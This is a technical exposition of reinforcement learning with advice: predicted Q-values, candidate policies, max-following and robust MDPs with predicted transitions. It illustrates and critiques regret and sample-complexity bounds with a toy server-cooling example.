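A table of predictions can be useless even if only one entry is wrong. Golowich and Moitra show this with a single state in which the best action earns 1 and all the others earn 1 − Δ. With 50 actions and Δ = 0.01, a table that gives 0.99 for every action is wrong only about the best one, but it does not show which action that is. Regret is then of order 50/Δ, or 5,000, as it would be without predictions. If the wrong entry is for an inferior action instead, regret falls to the order of 1/Δ, or 100.

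They therefore require the predictions to be a distillation of the true Q-function. This means that in every state and at every step, the predicted cost of the best action is no higher than its true cost. Other actions may have predicted costs that are equally low or lower.

The toy server hall has 12 combinations of hour, state and action. Suppose the predictions are the true Q-values from the training environment, and the operator then adds servers. Eight predictions remain exact. The table shows the other four and one exact prediction, for full cooling in a normal hall in the middle hour.

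| Hour and state | Action | Predicted cost | True cost | In the fooling set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, normal | Reduced | 5.1 | 10 | Yes |
| First, normal | Full | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| First, hot | Full | 16 | 17 | Yes |
| Middle, normal | Reduced | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Middle, normal | Full | 4 | 4 | No |

Extra heat can only raise costs, so none of the outdated predictions is too high, and they are still a distillation. The fooling set contains the combinations that could mislead the agent. A combination is in the set if its predicted cost is below the lowest true cost available in that state, or if its action is inferior and its predicted cost equals that lowest cost. Here the set has 4 of the 12 combinations.

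The reverse change violates the condition. Suppose the predictions come from the hall with extra servers, and the operator then removes those servers. The predicted costs in the first hour are 10 for reduced cooling and 7 for full cooling, but the true ones are 5.1 and 6. An agent that trusts the predictions uses full cooling for two hours and reduced cooling in the last, at a total cost of 7. This matches the table's prediction, so the agent can't detect the error from the cost it observes, even though that cost is 1.9 above the optimum in every episode.

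An operator can always satisfy the condition by lowering the predictions. Subtracting 4.9 from every entry of this second table makes it a distillation, but the fooling set then contains 9 of the 12 combinations. A table that predicts zero cost everywhere is a distillation of every MDP, but it rules out almost nothing.

### How the agent checks the predictions

The algorithm of Golowich and Moitra, QLearningPreds, keeps its own upper and lower confidence bounds on each true Q-value, computed from the costs it has observed. It drops an action once the lower bound on that action's cost exceeds the upper bound on the cost of some other action. Each state goes through two phases at each step of the episode:

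- While the agent is still too uncertain about the state's value, it explores. It takes the remaining action with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds and ignores the predictions.
- Once the uncertainty falls below a threshold, it takes the remaining action with the lowest predicted cost. If its own upper bound for an action is lower than the prediction, it uses the bound instead.

States can change phase at different times, but no state returns to the exploration phase. The agent also corrects the predicted costs as it gathers data, but only by raising them. If the predicted cost of reduced cooling is too low, the agent tries it and raises the prediction until another action looks better. If the predicted cost is too high, as it is after servers are removed, the agent would never try reduced cooling in the second phase, so only the exploration phase can uncover the mistake.

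Correcting the predictions is harder in an MDP than in a problem with one state, because the estimate for one hour depends on the estimate for the next, so errors can build up over an episode. The agent therefore keeps its corrected predictions separate from its confidence bounds, which do not rely on the predictions.

### The regret bounds

If the operator knows that the predictions are a distillation, the agent can skip the exploration phase. Let F be the fooling set and |F| its size. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is then at most the smaller of

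√(T⁵ × |F| × N) and the sum of T⁴/Δ over all combinations in F,

where Δ is now the extra expected cost of taking that action instead of the best one. Without predictions, the comparable bound has SA in place of |F| under the square root, and its sum covers all inferior actions. In the example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, SA is 10,000. If the fooling set has 100 members, the square-root bound is ten times lower.

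The second expression grows only with the logarithm of N, but it is infinite if F contains an optimal action, because that action's Δ is zero. Only the square-root bound then applies, as in the hall with extra servers, where the predicted cost of full cooling in the first hour is 6 instead of 7.

If nobody can be sure of the distillation condition, the agent has to explore. The amount depends on a parameter φ between 0 and 1. Golowich and Moitra call it λ, but it falls as trust in the predictions rises. Regret is at most of order

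√(SAT¹⁰N/φ) for arbitrary predictions, and √(φ × SAT¹⁰N) + √(|F|T⁵N) for a distillation.

The table leaves out the powers of T and the logarithms. It assumes that SA is 1,000, |F| is 10 and N is 10 billion. With these values, learning without predictions gives about 3.2 million.

| φ | Regret if the predictions are a distillation | Regret for arbitrary predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 million | 3.2 million |
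| 0.1 | 1.3 million | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.6 million | 32 million |

Reducing the loss from exploration tenfold thus raises the worst-case regret tenfold. An operator can also set the largest acceptable regret, from which the algorithm calculates how much to explore. In this example, a limit of 10 million corresponds to φ = 0.1.

The trade-off can be better for easy problems, in which either the predictions are perfect or every inferior action is worse than the best one by at least some constant. With perfect predictions and φ set to √(SA/N), Golowich and Moitra's theorem gives regret of order (SA)^(3/4) × N^(1/4), which grows with the number of episodes N, though much more slowly than √N. They report a stronger result for this choice of φ, regret of order SA regardless of N, but it does not follow from their theorem.

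The powers of T matter in practice. With T = 10, SA = 1,000 and φ = 1, the bound for arbitrary predictions falls below the largest possible regret only after about 10¹³ steps, while the best bounds without predictions do so after about 100,000. Golowich and Moitra did not try to reduce the dependence on T, so their result shows how regret scales with the quality of the predictions but is of little use as a numerical limit.

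The distillation bound is also sensitive to small errors. If every state has an action whose extra cost plus any overestimate of its cost is at most ε, regret can rise by on the order of 4ε(T + 1)T² per episode. With T = 10 and ε = 0.001, this term is 4.4 per episode, out of a possible 10.

In this setting the table of predictions is free, but some advisers charge for each answer. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that can pay to consult a language model. The agent asks only if the estimated benefit, minus a margin β for error, is at least the price. If the estimate is within β of the truth, the agent misses less than 2β of net benefit per decision. This does not limit total regret, because the rule ignores how an early answer can change what the agent learns later.

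### Several policies as advice

Advice can also consist of a few complete policies, one of which may suit the current environment. A robot might have a good policy for each type of terrain but no sensor that identifies the terrain. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) presents an algorithm, RLPA, that finds the best of n such policies in one long run. It uses only the actions the policies suggest and the rewards that follow.

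Like DBAR, the algorithm that runs one controller at a time, RLPA has to allow for the state in which one candidate leaves the next. Azar and colleagues measure this effect by a policy's span, the largest difference in total future reward that the starting state can make under that policy. If the span is 10 and a candidate has run for 1,000 steps over 10 separate turns, the starting states can distort its average reward by at most 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1. If the same 1,000 steps are split into 1,000 turns, the possible distortion rises to 10, which makes the average useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

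RLPA therefore gives the candidates long turns:

1. For each candidate, it adds a margin for uncertainty to the average reward so far.
2. It picks the candidate with the highest total and follows it until that candidate's number of steps has doubled.
3. If the candidate's average falls further than the margins allow, RLPA ends the turn early and discards the candidate.

The last rule catches policies whose effects take a long time to appear. For instance, a cooling policy might save energy for weeks while heat builds up in the walls, so its early average would be excellent but its margin would be too narrow.

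The correct margin depends on the span of the best candidate, which is unknown. RLPA starts with a small guess for the span and increases it over a series of trials, each twice as long as the one before. Every trial starts again with all the candidates, because RLPA may have discarded the best one when an earlier guess was too small.

Azar and colleagues prove that with n candidate policies, regret against the best candidate over T steps is of order √(nT) + n, ignoring logarithmic factors. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that learns without advice, has a bound of order S√(AT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 4 candidates, the factor multiplying √T is about 31,600 for UCRL2 and 2 with advice. If the best candidate is clearly better than the others, regret grows only with a power of log T.

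However, RLPA's regret is measured against the best candidate policy, which may earn less than the optimal policy. If the best candidate earns 0.8 per step and the optimal policy 0.9, RLPA can earn 100,000 less than the optimum over a million steps and still have no regret by this definition.

Given a learned policy and a baseline as its two candidates, RLPA approaches the performance of the better one, as DBAR does. But RLPA requires that the MDP not change over time and that the best candidate reach the same long-run average reward from every state. The machine that nobody can repair fails the second condition, because the best candidate earns less once another candidate has broken the machine.

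The theorem is also useful only for long runs. With two candidates, a 5% chance of failure and the recommended guess of log T for the span, the bound on regret per step is 0.53 after 100 million steps and 0.07 after 10 billion. After a million steps it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The bound applies only once the guess has reached the true span, which takes about 22,000 steps for a span of 10 and 485 million for a span of 20. If the guess grew as T^(1/4), it would reach 20 after only 160,000 steps, but regret would be of order T^(3/4).

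RLPA did much better than this in a simulated grid world. Azar and colleagues built four versions of the grid that differed in which directions of movement worked reliably, and gave RLPA the optimal policy for each. Over 100,000 steps, RLPA's regret hardly changed with the size of the grid, while UCRL2's rose. A variant of UCRL2 that was given all four models did better than RLPA on small grids but worse on large ones. The optimal policy was always among the candidates, so the experiment did not test RLPA when all the candidates are mediocre.

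The number of candidates can matter even less when the candidates are models of the environment. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of models, if the models differ enough to be told apart.

### Following the best candidate in each state

RLPA looks for one policy to use everywhere, but different candidates may be best in different states. In *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) analyse a policy they call max-following, which in each state uses the candidate that would do best if followed from then on. They prove that max-following is at least as good as every candidate from every state.

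The proof compares two consecutive steps. Suppose candidate k is best in the current state. Its value there is the immediate reward plus its expected value in the next state. In that next state, the best candidate's value is at least as high as k's. Switching to the best candidate at each step therefore never lowers the expected total reward.

In the toy server hall, suppose one candidate always uses reduced cooling and the other always uses full cooling.

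| Environment | Always reduced | Always full | Max-following | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.9 | 9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| More servers | 15.5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

In the training environment, reduced cooling is the better candidate when the hall is normal. When the hall is hot in the middle hour, the cost from then on would be 22 with reduced cooling and 16 with full cooling, so the agent changes to full cooling, a switch that neither candidate makes by itself.

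The improvement can be much larger. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three positions in a row and a reward of 1 for every move. A policy that always goes right, or always goes left, reaches the end after at most two moves, so it earns at most 2. Max-following turns round at each end, so it earns 100 in 100 steps.

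Max-following is not always optimal. It scores each candidate as if that candidate would stay in control, so it can choose a tiny immediate reward over a move that leads to a larger reward only after a change of candidate. If one candidate is best in every state, max-following just copies it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also study a policy that looks one step ahead and maximizes the sum of the immediate reward and the best candidate value in the next state. This policy also does at least as well as every candidate, but neither method is always better than the other.

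### What the agent must know about each candidate

All this assumes that the agent knows each candidate's value in the current environment. If it still uses the values from training after the operator adds servers, it chooses reduced cooling too often and its cost is 11.5, which is worse than full cooling throughout.

Cheng and colleagues deal with unknown values in an algorithm called MAMBA. In each round, the agent follows its own policy up to a random moment and then lets a candidate finish the episode. The results train an estimate of that candidate's value, which the agent uses to improve its own policy. After R rounds, the best policy it has found is worth at least

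(value of the best candidate in the starting state) + (gain from looking ahead) − (limits of the policy class) − O(b + √(v/R)).

Here b is the bias and v the variance of the estimated direction of improvement. More rounds reduce the effect of variance but not of bias, so a lasting error in the value estimates can make the agent perform worse than its best candidate. In experiments with simulated robots, adding weaker candidates to the best one often sped up learning. The benefit shrank on harder tasks, where the agent had to spread the same amount of data over more value estimates.

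Two later papers change how the agent chooses whom to learn from. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) has the agent actively select candidates when it is unclear which one is best in a state. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the agent's current policy to the candidates, so the agent does not have to imitate the best of several poor candidates once it outperforms them.

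Hussing and colleagues replace the conditions on the agent's policy class with a condition only on how accurately values are estimated. Their algorithm, MaxIteration, builds a policy one step of the episode at a time. It runs the policy built so far to sample the states that policy reaches, estimates every candidate's value on those states, and at the next step follows the candidate with the highest estimate. The resulting policy is at most O(ε) worse than the best candidate if the mean squared error of each estimate is at most of order ε³/(nT⁴).

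For two candidates, 100 steps and ε = 1, this requires a mean squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, or a typical error of 0.00007 in values that can be as high as 100. Hussing and colleagues do not promise to match exact max-following, because tiny errors can make the agent earn far less. In one of their examples, exact max-following earns almost the maximum, but both candidates have values near zero at the start, so an arbitrarily small error can send the agent the wrong way and leave it with nothing. The guarantee still holds, because the better candidate would also have earned almost nothing.

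They tested a simplified version on robot-arm tasks, with two candidates trained for related tasks. It always did at least as well as the better candidate, and it solved some tasks that neither candidate could. In other cases it earned more reward but still failed the task. They aim for less than the optimal policy because, as a proof they cite shows, no efficient algorithm can learn that policy from such value estimates in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

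*Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each state its own weights on the candidates and adjusts them with experience. With n candidates, its regret over T rounds is typically of order √(T ln n), and the regret still grows more slowly than T for some biased value estimates.

### Low regret and safe episodes

None of these bounds rules out a disastrous early episode. Suppose an agent plays 10,000 episodes and can lose up to 10 in each. If it loses 10 in each of the first 100 and nothing afterwards, its regret is 1,000. An agent that loses 0.1 in every episode has the same regret but never has a disastrous episode. Limiting the cost of each episode requires a separate constraint, like the one ACD enforces at every step.

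Exploration makes early losses likely. In its first phase, QLearningPreds picks the action it has the least information about, however high its predicted cost. Even with a perfect table, it would try reduced cooling in a hot hall many times before it used the predicted costs of 22 and 14. An agent that skips this phase can still be unsafe, because if a dangerous action has a low predicted cost, the agent takes it until the prediction has risen enough.

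RLPA can identify a bad candidate only by running it. While its guess of the span is still too small, it can also discard a reliable baseline and run only the other candidates for the rest of the trial.

These theorems scale rewards or costs to lie between 0 and 1, which can make such losses look less serious than they are. If the heat penalty in the server hall is 1,000, an hour costs between 1 and 1,003, so one unit of regret represents a cost of 1,002. A regret of 100 looks small over a million episodes, but it can mean 100 hours of the worst possible overheating.

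Golowich and Moitra's bounds also assume that damage does not carry over from one episode to the next. In their model, a machine that breaks in the third episode can be working again at the start of the fourth. If nobody can repair it, the later episodes take place in a different MDP, and the regret bound no longer applies.

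## Advice about how the environment behaves

A predictor can also supply transition probabilities, rather than actions, costs or policies, and leave the user to choose the policy. In the toy server hall, the prediction could be a single number, a 10% chance that reduced cooling overheats a normal hall. Solving the Bellman equation with that number gives the trained policy, which costs 5.1 if the prediction is right and 11.5 if the true chance is 50%. A user can guard against such an error by planning for a range of probabilities, or by sampling the real environment and using the prediction only to reduce the number of samples needed.

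### Planning for a set of probabilities

A robust MDP replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a known set of tables, one of which is true. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the table that is worst for that policy. The robust policy has the best worst case, and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that it performs at least as well as this worst case under every table in the set.

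The set usually comes from data. Suppose reduced cooling has overheated a normal hall in 5 of 50 hours. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then puts the true chance between 0 and about 29% with 95% confidence. Rounding up gives a set containing every value from 0 to 30%. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) argue that sets built from such inequalities make the resulting policies too cautious, and use Bayesian inference to choose the set's size and position instead. The inequality is loose here, since an exact binomial interval for the same data has an upper limit of about 22%.

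The same backward calculation gives the robust policy when it uses the worst allowed probability for each action. In the last hour, the cost is 1 in a normal hall and 11 in a hot one. In the middle hour, if the hall is normal, the worst-case cost is 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 5 for reduced cooling and 4 for full cooling. In the first hour, it is 1 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14 = 8 for reduced cooling and 7 for full cooling. The robust policy therefore runs full cooling for the first two hours and reduced cooling in the last, at a cost of 7 whatever the chance of overheating.

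### Rectangularity

This calculation picks the worst probability separately for each state and action. That is valid if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for any other. Suilen and colleagues give an example with three unknown probabilities. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the probability for one action must be twice that for another action in the same state, the set is only s-rectangular, because different states are still independent. If the third probability, in another state, must also equal one of these two, the set is not rectangular.

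Under s-rectangularity, the best policy may have to randomize. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, either action alone reaches the good state with probability only 0.1 in the worst case. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches it with probability 0.5 for every p. This works only if nature must choose p before seeing the result of the toss, an assumption that Suilen and colleagues say papers often leave implicit.

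Rectangular sets can be far too pessimistic when one unknown factor affects several states. Suppose the wind overheats an eastern hall with probability p and a western hall with probability 1 − p, where p again lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected number of overheated halls is exactly one for every p. A rectangular set ignores the connection and allows both probabilities to be 0.9, which raises the expected number to 1.8. General sets can keep the connection, but *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best policy for them is NP-hard, even among policies that depend only on the current state and time. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose a factor model as a compromise between rectangular and general sets.

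Even with a rectangular set, policies can tie in the worst case. Suppose the operator can narrow the range in the server hall to between 0 and 20%. The trained policy now costs 7 in the worst case, the same as the robust policy, but under the predicted 10% it costs 5.1 instead of 7. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues study policies that have the same worst case but differ under less adverse transitions. A prediction can break such a tie without any loss of robustness, but in most cases the operator has to give up some robustness.

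### Weighing the prediction against the worst case

*Plan for the Worst With Advice* (NeurIPS 2025) gives the decision-maker a set of possible transition probabilities and a prediction of them. Robustness is the policy's performance under the worst transitions in the set, and consistency is its performance under the predicted ones. The paper proposes a family of optimisation problems whose solutions are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy improves one measure without worsening the other. A selection algorithm picks from a set of these policies one that is max-min optimal across the two measures.

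In the server hall, the predicted chance of overheating is 10% and the set runs from 0 to 30%. Three policies are worth comparing with full cooling throughout. If q is the chance of overheating, the trained policy costs 3 + 22q − 10q², a policy of full cooling for one hour and then reduced cooling costs 5 + 10q, and the robust policy costs 7 for every q. The first two costs increase with q, so they are highest at q = 30%.

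To apply a max-min rule, one can score each policy under the prediction and in the worst case. Each score is the lowest achievable cost (5.1 under the prediction, 7 in the worst case) divided by the policy's own cost. The rule picks the policy whose lower score is highest.

| Policy | Predicted cost | Worst cost | Pareto-optimal? | Scores | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 5.1 | 8.7 | Yes | 1.00 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
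| Full for one hour, then reduced | 6 | 8 | Yes | 0.85 and 0.88 | **0.85** |
| Full for two hours, then reduced | 7 | 7 | Yes | 0.73 and 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Full throughout | 9 | 9 | No | 0.57 and 0.78 | 0.57 |

The max-min rule chooses the compromise here because the costs are scaled. With raw costs, the prediction would have no effect. The predicted table belongs to the set, so a policy's worst cost is never below its predicted cost, and the rule would always choose the robust policy.

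The choice of policy also depends on the form of the optimisation problem. If the operator minimises the predicted cost subject to a worst cost of at most 8, the solution among these four is the compromise. Minimising a weighted average of the two costs never selects the compromise, because for any weights either the trained policy or the robust one has a lower average.

An operator who chooses the trained policy with probability 0.55 and the robust policy otherwise has a predicted cost of 5.96 and a worst-case cost of 7.94, both lower than the compromise's. The compromise is therefore Pareto-optimal only among policies that do not randomise. According to *Plan for the Worst With Advice*, the optimal solutions of its problems are deterministic and depend only on the current state, under standard assumptions on the uncertainty set. Those assumptions must be stronger than s-rectangularity,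 since the optimal policy in Grand-Clément's example may have to randomise even when robustness is the only aim.

### The cost of checking a prediction

In *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices*, Lyu, Jiang and Cheung (2025) study an agent that tries to find a policy within ε of optimal using as few samples as possible. The agent has a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and draws a next state from the true transition probabilities. It also receives a predicted transition matrix, which Lyu and colleagues think is often easier to obtain than predicted Q-values.

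Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for less the later they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay, so the total can be at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Let H be this maximum, which works like a horizon, and let N be the number of state-action pairs. Without a prediction, the best algorithms need on the order of H³N/ε² samples, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

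With a perfect prediction, the agent could compute the best policy without any samples. The difficulty is that it does not know that the prediction is perfect. Theorem 1 concerns an algorithm that succeeds in one particular environment, with probability above 1 − δ, when the prediction is exactly right. If it uses at most

H³ × (N/3 − 1) × ln(1/(4.1δ)) / (300ε²)

samples there, it fails in some other environment for which it receives the same prediction. For H = 10, N = 3,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 528,000 samples. Apart from constants and logarithms, this is as many as the agent would need with no prediction at all.

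In the proof, each action in a starting state leads to its own machine, which earns 1 per step until it fails. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, an ordinary machine survives each step with probability 0.9630, and the prediction correctly identifies one that survives with probability 0.9648. In the second environment, one of the supposedly ordinary machines survives with probability 0.9667. The agent must test every machine many times to rule this out, and the prediction was supposed to save that testing.

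The written proof applies to estimating the optimal values, not to choosing a policy. Its construction allows starting states with only one action, where every policy is optimal and no samples are necessary. One can repair the argument by giving each starting state at least two actions, with one better by more than ε under the prediction and another better by more than ε in the second environment. An algorithm that hardly samples the other actions then makes the wrong choice in the second environment. The required number of samples is still of order H³N/ε².

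### An algorithm that uses the prediction anyway

Lyu and colleagues then compare their method with a narrower class, primal-dual algorithms, whose best known bound is H⁴N/ε². Their algorithm, OpPMD, keeps an estimated value for every state and a weight for every state-action pair. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It draws a pair according to the current weights, samples a next state and adjusts the state values.
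2. It draws another pair uniformly at random, samples a next state and adds the result to a growing data set.
3. It uses all the data in this set to estimate how much better or worse each pair is than the current state values imply.
4. It uses the predicted table to anticipate the next such estimate, and shifts weight towards the pairs that look better.

The final policy chooses each action in proportion to its average weight in that state. OpPMD updates the weights in smaller steps as the differences between its estimates and the prediction accumulate, so it does not need the prediction's accuracy in advance.

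The prediction error, Dist, is the largest total difference between the predicted and true probabilities for any state-action pair. In the server hall, a prediction of 10% when the truth is 50% gives a Dist of 0.8, because the chance of staying normal is also wrong by 0.4. Theorem 2 states that, up to logarithms, OpPMD needs as many samples as the largest of

H⁴|S|/ε², H⁴N × min{1, Dist²}/ε² and H²N/ε,

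where |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, 100 states, 10,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100 million for a perfect prediction and 10 billion when Dist is 1 or more. The best methods without predictions need about 1 billion. By this formula, OpPMD would beat them only if Dist were below about 0.32. The possible saving over earlier primal-dual methods is at most a factor of N/|S|, the average number of actions per state.

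However, the theorem cannot hold as stated when there are many actions per state. Suppose a starting state has 10,000 actions, each of which leads to either a good or a bad state. The prediction gives every action a 50% chance of reaching the good state. One action's true chance is slightly higher, by just enough that failing to choose it loses more than 2ε in value. Dist is then of order ε, but the prediction doesn't show which action is better, as with the table of Q-values that was wrong only about the best action. Finding that action takes on the order of 1/ε² samples of each action, or about 100 million samples in total for ε = 0.01. Theorem 2 gives about 1 million. Both figures leave out constants, logarithms and powers of H. Constants cannot explain the difference, because it grows without limit as the number of actions increases and ε shrinks.

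OpPMD averages over all its past data to make its estimates less noisy, and the proof wrongly assumes that these estimates are correct on average given everything that happened before. The old samples have already influenced the current weights and state values. For example, an action that was lucky early on gains weight, and the same lucky samples keep raising its estimate. Fresh samples at every iteration would make the estimates correct on average, but the noise would no longer shrink, and the improved bound depends on the noise shrinking.

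Lyu and colleagues tested OpPMD on one simple MDP. They compared a run with a perfect prediction, a run with a prediction whose Dist exceeded 1, and an earlier primal-dual algorithm without predictions. The run with the perfect prediction did best, but they caution that this does not make OpPMD better in general, since the other runs had no accurate prediction. The experiment shows that OpPMD can benefit from good advice. It does not test how the number of samples depends on Dist, because it included no predictions of intermediate quality.

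### What each method needs to know

The advice-augmented robust MDP protects a plan against a wrong prediction, whereas OpPMD aims to reduce sampling when the prediction is right.

| | Robust MDP with advice | OpPMD |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | A set that contains the true transition probabilities, the rewards or costs, and a prediction | The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and a prediction of any quality |
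| Access to the environment | None needed while planning | A simulator that samples the true transitions |
| If the prediction is wrong | The worst-case bound still holds, provided the truth is in the set | Sampling can correct it, but takes longer |
| If the assumed model is wrong | The worst-case bound no longer applies | The policy suits the simulator, not the real system |

Both can fail when servers are added to the toy hall. The extra servers raise the chance of overheating to 50%, outside the set's range of 0 to 30%. The compromise policy then has a cost of 10, above its supposed worst case of 8. If the heat penalty also rises from 10 to 100, the cost becomes 55, because the set covers errors in the transition probabilities but not in the costs. OpPMD doesn't use such a set, but if its simulator still represents the hall with the old number of servers, more samples only bring it closer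 to the outdated trained policy.

Samples from the current environment can also make the robust plan less cautious. If the operator observes 5,000 hours of reduced cooling in a normal hall instead of 50, and 10% of them lead to overheating, the same inequality narrows the set to between about 8% and 12%. The trained policy's worst cost falls from 8.7 to about 5.5, the lowest in the table, so the operator no longer has to choose between consistency and robustness.
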